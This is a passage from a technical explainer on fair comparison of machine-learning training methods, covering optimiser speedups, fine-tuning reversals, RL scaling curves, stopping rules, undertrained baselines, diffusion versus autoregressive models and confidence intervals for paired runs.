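With $\eta = 0.01$, a step turns the matrix by at most about 0.01 radians, whatever its shape. Hyperball needs no weight decay for these matrices. It uses Adam for the embeddings and a few other parameters, because their size does carry information.

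On models with 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball had a token-equivalent speedup of 20% to 30%, and the gain grew with the length of training. Ordinary Muon gained only about 10%. The paper describes the baseline for the 20% to 30% figure in different ways, but it defines the metric using a curve fitted to AdamW.

A small test could easily have missed this advantage. On a public benchmark based on modded-nanogpt, Muon reached a loss of 3.2790 with weight decay and 3.2782 with Hyperball, both after 3,325 steps. The benefit was clearer for Adam, which needed 5,625 steps with weight decay and 4,875 with Hyperball.

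In the largest test, with 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens (about 1× Chinchilla), Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. That is about twice ordinary Muon's lead on the 1.2-billion model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, but the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. Since a better learning rate alone had made AdamW up to twice as fast in the earlier study, part of the 0.04 could come from poor AdamW settings. The two runs also differ in both optimiser and norm control, so the comparison can't show how much Hyperball itself contributed.

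### A reversal after fine-tuning

All these speedups are in pretraining loss, the loss on general text before fine-tuning. Most users care about the model after fine-tuning, and the optimiser that gives the better pretraining loss may not give the better fine-tuned model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (November 2026) pretrained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with Muon and AdamW, on up to 154 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on four datasets, covering mathematics, instructions and music, with a wide range of learning rates. The study includes nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs.

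Fine-tuning teaches a model a new task but makes it forget some of what it knew. After fine-tuning, the team measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on the original kind of text. A higher fine-tuning learning rate usually increases both learning and forgetting, so each pretrained model has a curve of best available trade-offs. The fine-tuning gap is the average distance between the Muon and AdamW curves.

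Muon had a better curve than AdamW on the mathematics dataset StackMathQA at 60 million parameters and 2.4 billion pretraining tokens. With more pretraining data, AdamW had the better curve, although Muon's pretraining loss was lower at every data size. AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per parameter in the 30-million-parameter model and at only 10 in the 600-million-parameter model. These crossovers are closer together in total tokens, at about 9.6 billion and 6 billion.

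Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the reversal. The team repeated the comparison with pretraining settings chosen for the best results after fine-tuning, and AdamW still overtook Muon. They also gave Muon an advantage by fine-tuning the Muon models with both optimisers and the AdamW models only with AdamW.

Li and colleagues suggest that the reason lies in how firmly a model prefers the correct token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Their margin-to-spread ratio is

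$$\frac{\text{correct logit} - \text{average incorrect logit}}{\text{standard deviation of the incorrect logits}}.$$

The ratio is the correct logit minus the average incorrect logit, divided by the standard deviation of the incorrect logits. If the correct logit is 12 and the incorrect ones have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 5. When the ratio is high, small random changes to the logits are less likely to push a wrong token above the right one. Muon models had a higher ratio than AdamW models after short pretraining but a lower one after long pretraining, the same pattern as in the fine-tuning results.

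The team also proved a related result for a much simpler model, a single matrix that stores pairs of random vectors. After one training step with enough data, plain gradient descent has a higher ratio than Muon, by a factor that approaches $3\pi/8 \approx 1.18$ as the data grows. This supports the explanation, but the proof is for gradient descent, not AdamW. In the language models, the ratio and the fine-tuning gap don't always change sign at the same amount of data.

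The result could matter a great deal for published models, which are often trained on around 1,000 tokens per parameter. But the largest model in the study had 600 million parameters, and the experiments used ordinary Muon. Hyperball changes how the weights grow during training, so it would need a separate test.

### Ceilings and speeds in reinforcement learning

Researchers also compare trends when they train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. The pass rate is the share of correct answers on problems kept out of training. A recipe is the full set of training choices, including the loss, the batch size and the maximum length of an answer.

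Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to compare such recipes. They fitted the pass rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the initial pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the recipe has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. A recipe can therefore have a high ceiling but approach it slowly.

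In an invented example, two recipes start at a pass rate of 30% and have $B=1$. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 50% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 3,000 hours.

| Processor hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **40.0%** | 37.5% |
| 3,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 9,000 | 48.0% | **52.5%** |
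| 27,000 | 49.3% | **57.0%** |

A comparison at 1,000 hours would favour the wrong recipe for anyone who plans to train for 9,000. Khatri and colleagues found cases of this. Using larger batches and allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 each slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Several popular changes, such as different ways to normalise the rewards, mainly affected how quickly performance improved.

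The ceiling depends on the whole recipe, so the same change can affect it differently in different recipes. In the team's starting recipe, computing the network's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In their final recipe, ScaleRL, removing the higher precision made little difference on the same 8-billion-parameter model.

Small differences between ceilings can also be due to chance. The team trained ScaleRL three times and the fitted ceilings varied by up to ±0.015, so they treated differences below 0.02 as noise. When they removed one component of ScaleRL at a time, most of the ceilings were too similar to tell apart. They then gave all these recipes the same ceiling, refitted the curves and compared their steepness, $B$. ScaleRL's loss function had $B = 2.01$, compared with 1.77 for the older DAPO loss.

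The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. For the longest run, the team fitted a power law (the kind of curve used for pretraining loss) and got a ceiling of 1.0 using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 hours, but 0.74 when they started at 5,000 hours. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 for both ranges, and the run levelled off near 0.65. This is good evidence for the S-shaped curve, although it comes from one run.

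In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) give theoretical reasons for both S-shaped curves and log-linear ones, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The middle of an S-shaped curve is almost straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so both formulas may fit a run that ends there well, although only the S-shaped curve has a ceiling. The team found that how well either curve predicted later training depended on the mix of training data and the kind of test.

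A recipe with the highest ceiling on the pass rate, in Khatri and colleagues' sense, could also rank lower for a user who can generate many answers and check them. On several mathematics tests, Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. But on a planning task called BoxNet, a model trained on mathematics improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

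### Predictions beyond the largest run

Trend comparisons are most useful, but also least reliable, for models that nobody has trained yet. For each optimiser, Wen and colleagues fitted a formula with five constants to 16 losses from all four model sizes. They predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW on a model with 7 billion parameters at 1× Chinchilla, where the formulas give losses of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either formula on the data it was fitted to (0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW), and the model is almost six times as large as any in the study. There is good evidence that Muon's lead shrinks as models grow to 1.2 billion parameters, but the prediction that AdamW overtakes it is little better than a guess.

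The largest runs in a study tend to be the least tuned, and this can create a false trend. Suppose two methods are equally good at every size when well tuned, but the best learning rate of one changes faster with size. If researchers copy the settings from small models, that method will seem to get worse as models grow. This is a realistic worry for Muon. When Wen, Dang and colleagues varied the depth of a narrow network from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate changed about fourfold for ordinary Muon and about 1.4-fold for Muon with Hyperball.

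In the earlier study, Wen and colleagues tried two learning rates for Muon on the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 1×, 2× and 4×. The choice changed the loss by 0.005 to 0.013, more than Muon's lead at 8×, where they tried only one learning rate. Some of the decline in Muon's speedup could therefore come from the choice of learning rate.

A fitted curve also can't predict a breakdown that hasn't started. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 hours because too many answers exceeded the length limit. A smooth curve fitted to its first 3,000 hours would not have predicted this.

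Defenders of trend comparisons can reply that nobody who trains a large model can avoid extrapolating. Someone who tests two methods at one size and applies the result to a larger model assumes that the gap stays the same, which is a stronger assumption than a fitted trend and has less evidence behind it. Researchers can also check a fitted curve by leaving out their largest run and predicting it. Khatri and colleagues fitted the ScaleRL curve to the first 50,000 hours and continued training to 100,000, and the later pass rates followed the prediction closely. The AdamW curve for the 130-million-parameter model did worse on this kind of check, missing the loss at 16× by 0.012, more than half of Muon's lead at 8×.

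## When to stop training and how to read the curves

Researchers disagree about when to end each training run in a comparison. Some train each method until it stops improving. Others stop both methods after an amount of training they fixed in advance. A third group keeps the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the best validation score, which may come at a different time for each method.

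These stopping rules support different claims. Training each method until it stops improving shows which one can perform better on the given data. Training for a fixed length shows which is better after that much training, but not which is better at other lengths. Keeping the checkpoint with the best validation score shows which method gives the better model when training length is tuned like any other hyperparameter.

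Each rule can also mislead. Few people can afford to train a large language model until its loss stops falling. Training that long also makes a method that overfits look bad, when users would have stopped the run earlier. With a fixed horizon, the choice of horizon may decide which method wins. Choosing by validation score can let one method train ten times as long as the other, and then the result is little help in comparing how much compute they need. A fixed horizon suits language models that train on fresh text, because those runs usually end when the budget runs out. When methods go over a small dataset many times, stopping at the best validation score is closer to what people do in practice.

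### Learning-rate decay and crossing curves

The loss in the middle of a run is a poor guide to the loss at the end, because the learning rate is still high. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, and suppose that each gradient contains random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. At a constant learning rate $\eta$, the weight never settles at the minimum. Its variance $V$ levels off when

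$$V = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2, \quad\text{so}\quad V \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\lambda}.$$

This adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda V = \eta\sigma^2/4$ to the average loss. The extra loss is proportional to the learning rate, and it disappears when the rate decays to zero.

A high learning rate also has an advantage, because it moves the slowly changing weights further. Suppose method A uses a high rate and method B a lower one. Just before the decay, A has 0.05 of excess loss from the slowly changing weights and 0.10 from noise, while B has 0.10 and 0.03. B's total is lower, at 0.13 against 0.15 for A. Once the decay has removed the noise, A's excess loss is lower, at 0.05 against 0.10 for B.

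Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers could cross several times while the learning rate fell. In one experiment, changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first but level off too early. They recommend comparing optimisers only at the final checkpoint.

Each horizon therefore needs its own run, with a schedule that ends at that horizon. For horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, that takes 15 units of training per method. A warmup-stable-decay schedule reduces this total. It holds the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end, so researchers can train once at the constant rate and branch off a short decay for each horizon. If each decay is the last tenth of its run, the shared part takes 7.2 units and the four decays take 1.5, for a total of 8.7. However, the four results share most of their training, so they don't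 count as independent runs.

Training for longer can change the ranking of optimisers even when every run finishes its schedule. Muon was the best optimiser in Wen and colleagues' shorter runs. At 16× Chinchilla, Soap beat Muon on the 130-million and 300-million-parameter models, and NAdamW also beat Muon on the smaller one.

An earlier paper, *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023), found this problem in several papers on efficient training. Researchers train the baseline and the new method for the same number of steps, and the new method finishes sooner because its steps are faster. They then compare it with the baseline at that moment, before the baseline's learning rate has finished decaying, and claim a speedup. The paper recommends defining the learning-rate schedule in the same unit as the budget, so that if the budget is set in hours, the learning rate decays according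 to the hours elapsed.

They tested six methods on two language models, BERT and T5, with budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a reference machine. These are the T5 results, averaged over three seeds. The score measures how closely the model's answers to written instructions match reference answers.

| Method | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AdamW) | 34.2 | 38.3 | **39.5** |
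| Layer stacking | **38.9** | **39.2** | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Lion | 20.8 | 30.7 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 26.7 | 31.5 | 34.1 |

Layer stacking trains a shallow network first and then copies its layers to make a deeper one. It led the baseline by 4.7 points after 6 hours but trailed it by 0.6 after 24. On BERT, it was still 1.1 points ahead after 24 hours on one group of tests, GLUE, but the baseline's GLUE score had a standard deviation of 1.1 between seeds, so that lead is weak evidence.

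### Baselines that stopped too early

BERT is also the best-known example of an undertrained baseline. Google released it in 2018, and within a year newer models such as XLNet had overtaken it. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) retrained BERT with a better training procedure and concluded that the original had been significantly undertrained. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the large BERT model had scored 86.6% and XLNet 89.8%. The retrained model scored 90.2%.

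Longer training explains only part of the 3.6-point gain over BERT. The team's first model, trained on roughly the original amount of text, scored 89.0%. Adding about ten times as much text raised this to 89.3%, and going from 100,000 steps to 500,000 raised it to 90.2%, so the extra steps account for 0.9 points. The first 2.4 points came from several changes, including larger batches, a different way of masking words and the removal of a second training task. Some of those 2.4 points also reflect extra training, because with the larger batches, 100,000 steps covered about three times as many text sequences as BERT's original million steps. Even the longest run showed no sign of overfitting, so training for longer could have raised the score further.

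Papers still compare methods after very short training. CLIP is a model from OpenAI that matches images with text. Researchers often adapt it to a new task by training a small number of extra parameters on a few labelled images. *PERL* (Carnemolla, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to do this with about 6,000 parameters. In the main experiments, PERL and ten other trained methods were each trained for one epoch with 16 images per class. In an appendix, the other methods were retrained for their own default numbers of epochs, while PERL stayed at one. The scores combine accuracy on classes from the training data with accuracy on new classes, across 11 datasets.

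| Method | One epoch | Rivals at default length |
|---|---|---|
| PERL | 74.79 | 74.79 (one epoch) |
| PromptSRC | 75.66 | 79.97 |
| MMRL++ | 73.07 | **81.77** |
| TCP | 66.80 | 79.51 |
| CoOp | 70.67 | 71.66 |

Two of the ten other methods beat PERL after one epoch, and nine beat it at their default training lengths. Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that PERL's average remains competitive with all except the two strongest methods, but seven of the nine that beat it lead by more than 3 points.

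The one-epoch result is still useful to someone who can only train for one epoch, but it doesn't show that PERL is a better method in general. One warning sign was that three of the other methods scored lower after one epoch than CLIP did with no extra training (71.64). The appendix isn't a fair test of PERL either, since PERL might also improve with more epochs. A fairer comparison would tune the training length of all eleven methods on validation data.

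### Baselines that trained too long

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Adversarial training defends against this by training the network on such altered images. The robust error is the share of attacked test images that the network still gets wrong. By 2020, researchers had published many improvements to standard adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that stopping the standard method earlier lowered robust error as much as virtually all of the recent improvements had.

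TRADES was one of the leading newer methods, and its inventors had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues ran both methods and recorded the error throughout training.

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

If TRADES is judged at its best checkpoint and standard training at its end, TRADES seems to be ahead by 7 to 8 points. If both are judged by the same rule, the gap is less than 1 point, and which method is ahead depends on the rule.

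Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoints on the test set, so both figures in that column are probably a little too low. But a drop of 8 points is too large to be luck, because standard training's error varied by only about 0.4 over its last five epochs.

This case is also an exception to the advice to compare only final checkpoints. The best checkpoint came shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, and then the network began to overfit. Smoother schedules didn't help, since their best checkpoints were worse. Waiting for the learning rate to finish decaying makes sense when more training still helps, as it usually does on fresh text. When a method overfits, researchers need to search for the best training length for both the method and the baseline.

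### Diffusion and autoregressive models on repeated text

Nearly all well-known language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the tokens before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and it generates text by starting with every token hidden and filling them in over several steps. Training hides different tokens each time a passage is repeated, so repeated text stays useful for longer than it does for an autoregressive model. This matters because developers may run short of new text before they run short of compute.

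Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on small collections of text, for up to 800 epochs. With 100 million tokens of text, the autoregressive model had a much lower loss after one epoch, 7.07 against 10.65. But the best diffusion loss, 3.55 after 500 epochs, was lower than the best autoregressive loss, 3.71 after 50. They estimate that the compute diffusion needs to catch up grows as the amount of unique text to the power 2.17, so with ten times as much text it needs about 150 times as much compute.

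Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones earlier when the models were larger, and later when the training text was better or there was more of it. The timing also depended on the test. When they trained two models for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one early in training on the programming test MBPP, but only near the end on a second programming test, HumanEval. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small controlled comparison, found the same general pattern, with the autoregressive model learning faster but overfitting earlier.

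The main objection is that these autoregressive baselines lacked protection against overfitting. The usual weight decay of 0.1 comes from training on fresh text. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six tests and the autoregressive model 46.8%. Raising the autoregressive model's weight decay to 0.5 increased its average to 50.0%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, increased it to 51.3%.

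Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout and found that it helped but didn't close the gap. Neither result settles the matter, because Gao and colleagues report these improvements only for the autoregressive model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, strengthened the weight decay of both kinds, to 0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two. These are their validation losses with 100 million tokens of text:

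| Recipe | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, weight decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, weight decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | **3.47** | **3.42** | **3.37** |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Diffusion outperforms the autoregressive models at every size when weight decay is weak, but the autoregressive models are slightly ahead when it is strong. Most of diffusion's reported advantage therefore came from a poorly tuned baseline.

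It is harder to say whether autoregressive or diffusion models are better once both have strong weight decay. The team tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs for the autoregressive models, but reused only the resulting weight decay for the diffusion models. That favours the autoregressive models, but the table gives their final loss and the diffusion models' lowest loss at any epoch, which favours diffusion. The lowest loss can also come long before the planned end of training. The largest diffusion model with weak weight decay did best at epoch 141 of a planned 500, and a run planned to end at about that epoch might have done better still.

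The autoregressive loss is exact, while the usual diffusion loss is an upper bound that can make the model look worse than it is. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) calculated an exact loss by scoring each text in the order the diffusion model would choose to fill it in. Without any change to the trained models, this lowered the estimated compute that diffusion needs to match an autoregressive model from 17.8 to 12.8 times the autoregressive model's compute. Their fitted curves imply a correction of about 0.05 in loss at the largest budget. A similar correction to the models in the table would remove most of the 0.06 gap at 257 million parameters and reverse the 0.02 gap at 664 million.

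The best stopping point also depends on whether researchers measure loss or accuracy. Ni and colleagues found that an autoregressive model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests kept improving after its validation loss had started to rise. The probability it assigned to the right answers fell, but the probability it assigned to the wrong ones fell even more. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary autoregressive model's validation loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, but its accuracy did not begin to fall until after about 30,000.

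*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on both tasks overfitted after more than 32 passes over the text with the autoregressive task, and underfitted with fewer than 8.

### A test of convergence

To check whether a run has converged, researchers can fit a straight line to each seed's validation loss over a final window, such as the last tenth of training. The average slope times the length of the window gives the improvement to expect from another window of that length. If the run has converged, this improvement should be small compared with the variation between seeds. For example, if the loss falls by 0.0004 per epoch over the last 20 epochs, another 20 epochs should lower it by about 0.008. If the final losses of five seeds have a standard deviation of 0.003, that improvement is more than twice the standard deviation, so the run has not converged.

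A flat curve proves much less, because learning-rate decay flattens the end of almost any run. The second step is therefore to train both methods again from the start at twice the horizon, with the schedule stretched to fit. If $\Delta(H)$ is the new method's lead at horizon $H$, the quantity to examine is

$$\Delta(2H) - \Delta(H).$$

In Kaddour and colleagues' T5 experiments, the results with a 12-hour training budget did not predict which method would be better with a 24-hour budget. Layer stacking led the baseline by 0.9 points at 12 hours and trailed it by 0.6 at 24 hours. Between the two budgets, the baseline gained 1.2 points and layer stacking lost 0.3, while the standard deviations between seeds were only 0.1 to 0.4.

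If doubling the training horizon $H$ improves both methods by the same amount, neither has converged, but their ranking is the same at both lengths. Someone without the compute to run both methods at $2H$ can run them at $H/2$ instead, which takes a quarter as much. If the gap between the methods changed a lot between $H/2$ and $H$, it will probably keep changing.

### How to draw the curves

The horizontal axis should show the resource the claim is about, so a claim about saving time needs a time axis. The learning-rate schedules should end where the curves end. The vertical axis should show the same quantity for both methods, or the caption should explain the difference, as with the diffusion bound. When the loss starts at 10 and ends near 3, a gap of 0.02 is invisible on the full scale, so a second panel should enlarge the last part of training.

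Smoothing can shift a curve sideways. A common method replaces each loss $x_t$ with a running average:

$$s_t = \beta s_{t-1} + (1-\beta)x_t.$$

An exponential moving average with smoothing factor $\beta$ lags $\beta/(1-\beta)$ points behind a steadily falling curve, which is 99 points for $\beta = 0.99$. If one run records its loss every 10 steps and the other every 100, the lags are 990 and 9,900 steps, and the second method looks slower than it is. Heavy smoothing can also erase a short dip like the one in adversarial training. It is safer to smooth lightly, with the same lag in steps for every method, and to show the raw values faintly behind the smoothed line.

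A shaded band over seeds needs a label, because it could show the standard deviation, the standard error or the full range. With only a few seeds, showing every run is clearer. Xu, Wu and colleagues do this in their main figure, which shows the mean of five seeds, error bars of one standard deviation and a faint marker for each run. When both methods use the same seeds, plotting the difference between them is better still, because their bands can overlap even if one method wins with every seed.

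Noisy curves may cross many times, so researchers should define a crossover before they look at the results. For example, it could be the first of five evaluations in a row at which the new method leads by more than a chosen margin on a named test. Without such a definition, the results from Ni and colleagues' code models could be used to claim either an early or a late crossover. Researchers should also state whether the crossover is between curves within one pair of runs or between the final scores of separate runs with different horizons.

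Any single number leaves out part of the curve. The 24-hour T5 score does not show that layer stacking reached 38.9 within 6 hours, while the baseline was still at 38.3 after 12. The best robust error of standard adversarial training does not show how briefly the network stayed at that level. The area under the loss curve may not show that two curves cross, because a method's early lead can outweigh its worse final loss.

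Researchers should also avoid reporting the best test score from the whole of training, a practice in the metric-learning papers that favours methods whose scores fluctuate more. Suppose two methods have the same true accuracy, but their test scores fluctuate from epoch to epoch with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.1 points. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 test scores will be about 0.75 points too high for the first method and 0.25 for the second, so the first will appear half a point better.

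## How many runs it takes to show that one method is better

Even when both methods stop by the same rule, the gap between their scores may be luck. Three runs per method were enough to rule that out in some recent comparisons, but five were too few in others. The number needed depends on the size of the gap and how much the scores vary from run to run.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What changes | What reduces its effect |
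|---|---|---|
| Training seed | initial weights and data order | more training runs |
| Test items | which questions are in the test | more questions |
| Sampled answers | what a finished language model writes when asked again | more answers per question |
| Hyperparameter choice | which settings the search ends on | more complete searches |

A confidence interval reflects only the factors that varied in the experiment. Suppose researchers train each of two methods five times and score all ten models on the same test. An interval based on those scores covers variation from the training seed and from sampling the models' answers. It doesn't cover variation from the choice of test questions, because every model answered the same ones, or from the choice of hyperparameters, because the search ran only once.

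With $n$ runs per method, $N$ shared questions and $K$ sampled answers to each question, the variance of the measured advantage is roughly

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answer}}^2}{NK}\right)+\frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{item}}$ measures how much the new method's true advantage differs from question to question. Take a test of 30 questions, five runs per method, and standard deviations of 1 point for seeds, 40 for answers and 20 for items. With one answer per question, the measured advantage has a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Sampling 64 answers per question lowers this to 3.8. After that, more training runs hardly help, because the item term alone contributes 3.7 and does not depend on $n$.

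Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that when two models answer the same questions, the noise from sampling answers is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing them question by question and averaging many answers to each question lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. These thresholds apply to two finished models and don't account for how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

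*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) recommends using a new seed in each run for every source of randomness, including the split between training and test data. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues against comparing methods by varying only the seed. A method defines a family of models, one for each combination of hyperparameters, and varying the seed at one fixed setting samples only a "small biased slice" of that family. Of 85 language-processing papers Bethard checked, 24 compared methods by varying only the seed, and another 24 used a single fixed seed.

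Bethard's objection is right about claims that one method is better in general. Varying only the seed is enough for the narrower claim that one recipe, with its hyperparameters fixed, beats another. His remedy of sampling models across all hyperparameters would include settings nobody would use. Repeating the whole search with new seeds, as the AlgoPerf organisers did, is closer to what a user experiences, but it multiplies the compute needed.

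### An interval for paired runs

Here are invented accuracies for five pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair share their initial weights and data order.

| Pair | Baseline | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 70.6 | 71.2 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 70.5 | 71.2 | 0.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

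Let $\bar d$ be the mean difference, $s_d$ the standard deviation of the differences, and $n$ the number of pairs. If the pairs are independent and the true standard deviation is $\sigma_d$, the mean of $n$ differences has variance $\sigma_d^2/n$. Nobody knows $\sigma_d$, so researchers use $s_d$ in its place. For normally distributed differences, the ratio

$$\frac{\bar d-\Delta}{s_d/\sqrt n}$$

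then follows a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, where $\Delta$ is the true advantage. In 95% of experiments the ratio falls between $-t$ and $t$, where $t$ is the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the 95% interval

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}.$$

For five pairs, $t$ is 2.776, so the interval is $0.70 \pm 2.776\times0.316/\sqrt5 = 0.70\pm0.39$, or 0.31 to 1.09. It excludes zero, which is good evidence that the new method is better.

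With only the first three pairs, the mean is 0.63 and the standard deviation 0.38. But $t$ rises to 4.303, and the interval becomes $0.63\pm0.94$, or −0.31 to 1.57. This interval includes zero, so the result is inconclusive even though the new method won all three pairs by a similar average margin.

| Pairs | $t$ | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.706 | 8.98 $s_d$ |
| 3 | 4.303 | 2.48 $s_d$ |
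| 5 | 2.776 | 1.24 $s_d$ |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.72 $s_d$ |
| 20 | 2.093 | 0.47 $s_d$ |

The last column gives the smallest mean difference whose confidence interval excludes zero. Researchers should plan for more runs than it suggests, because with a true advantage of exactly that size, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time.

### An interval for unpaired runs

If the runs share nothing, there are no pairs to subtract, and the variances of the two means add. If method A has $n_A$ runs with standard deviation $s_A$, the estimated variance of its mean is $v_A=s_A^2/n_A$, and $v_B$ is the same quantity for method B. The Welch interval, which allows the two methods to have different variances, is

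$$\bar x_A-\bar x_B \pm t_\nu\sqrt{v_A+v_B},$$

where the t distribution has

$$\nu=\frac{(v_A+v_B)^2}{v_A^2/(n_A-1)+v_B^2/(n_B-1)}$$

degrees of freedom.

For the same ten scores, this gives $\nu\approx7.6$, $t\approx2.33$ and an interval of $0.70\pm0.91$, or −0.21 to 1.61. With the first three runs of each method, the interval is about −1.3 to 2.5.

The paired interval is narrower because a seed that was good for the baseline was usually good for the new method too. The variance of a difference is

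$$\sigma_d^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in a pair, here 0.89. Without pairing, it would take about 39 runs of each method to estimate the advantage as precisely as these five pairs do. (An appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues adds the two standard deviations for unpaired runs instead of the variances, which exaggerates the gain from pairing.)

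Pairing runs by seed can help just as much in real comparisons. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares a new reinforcement-learning method, VEPO, with GRPO, a widely used method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. Both methods were run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same three seeds, and VEPO's average score on six mathematics tests was higher by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The paired interval is 1.8 to 2.6, while the Welch formula gives about 1.0 to 3.4. Three pairs were enough here because the differences were large and almost identical.

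Pairing can also widen the interval. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, studied a way to save compute by skipping training examples whose loss has stabilised. They gave all methods the same initial weights and data order for each seed. In the main test, their method's accuracy differed from its predecessor's by −0.31, 0.50 and −0.20 points. The paired interval is ±1.09 around zero, while the Welch formula gives ±0.58 for the same scores. The paired interval is wider because the seed that suited one method happened to be bad for the other. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found, in experiments with an economic simulator, that reusing seeds reduces variance only when outcomes under the same seed are positively correlated.

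Three pairs are too few to tell whether a negative correlation is real. Researchers should therefore choose the analysis before they see the scores. If they calculate both intervals and report the narrower one, it will miss the true advantage more than 5% of the time.

### Overlapping error bars

Many papers draw a bar of one standard deviation around each method's mean and call the difference insignificant if the bars overlap. In the invented example, the bars overlap (69.8 to 71.2 and 70.7 to 71.7), yet the new method did better in every pair and the paired interval excludes zero. Standard-deviation bars show how much single runs vary, so they don't shrink as runs accumulate, and they don't reflect the pairing.

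Checking whether error bars overlap can't replace a significance test, because two means can differ significantly at the 5% level even when their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose two independent means have the same standard error, $SE$, and enough runs that the critical value of $t$ is about 1.96. Their intervals overlap until the means are $2\times1.96=3.92$ standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2\,SE$, so the difference is significant from $1.96\sqrt2=2.77$ standard errors. Bars of one standard error have the opposite problem, because they stop overlapping at 2 standard errors, before the difference is significant.

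Researchers should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

### Collapsed runs and outliers

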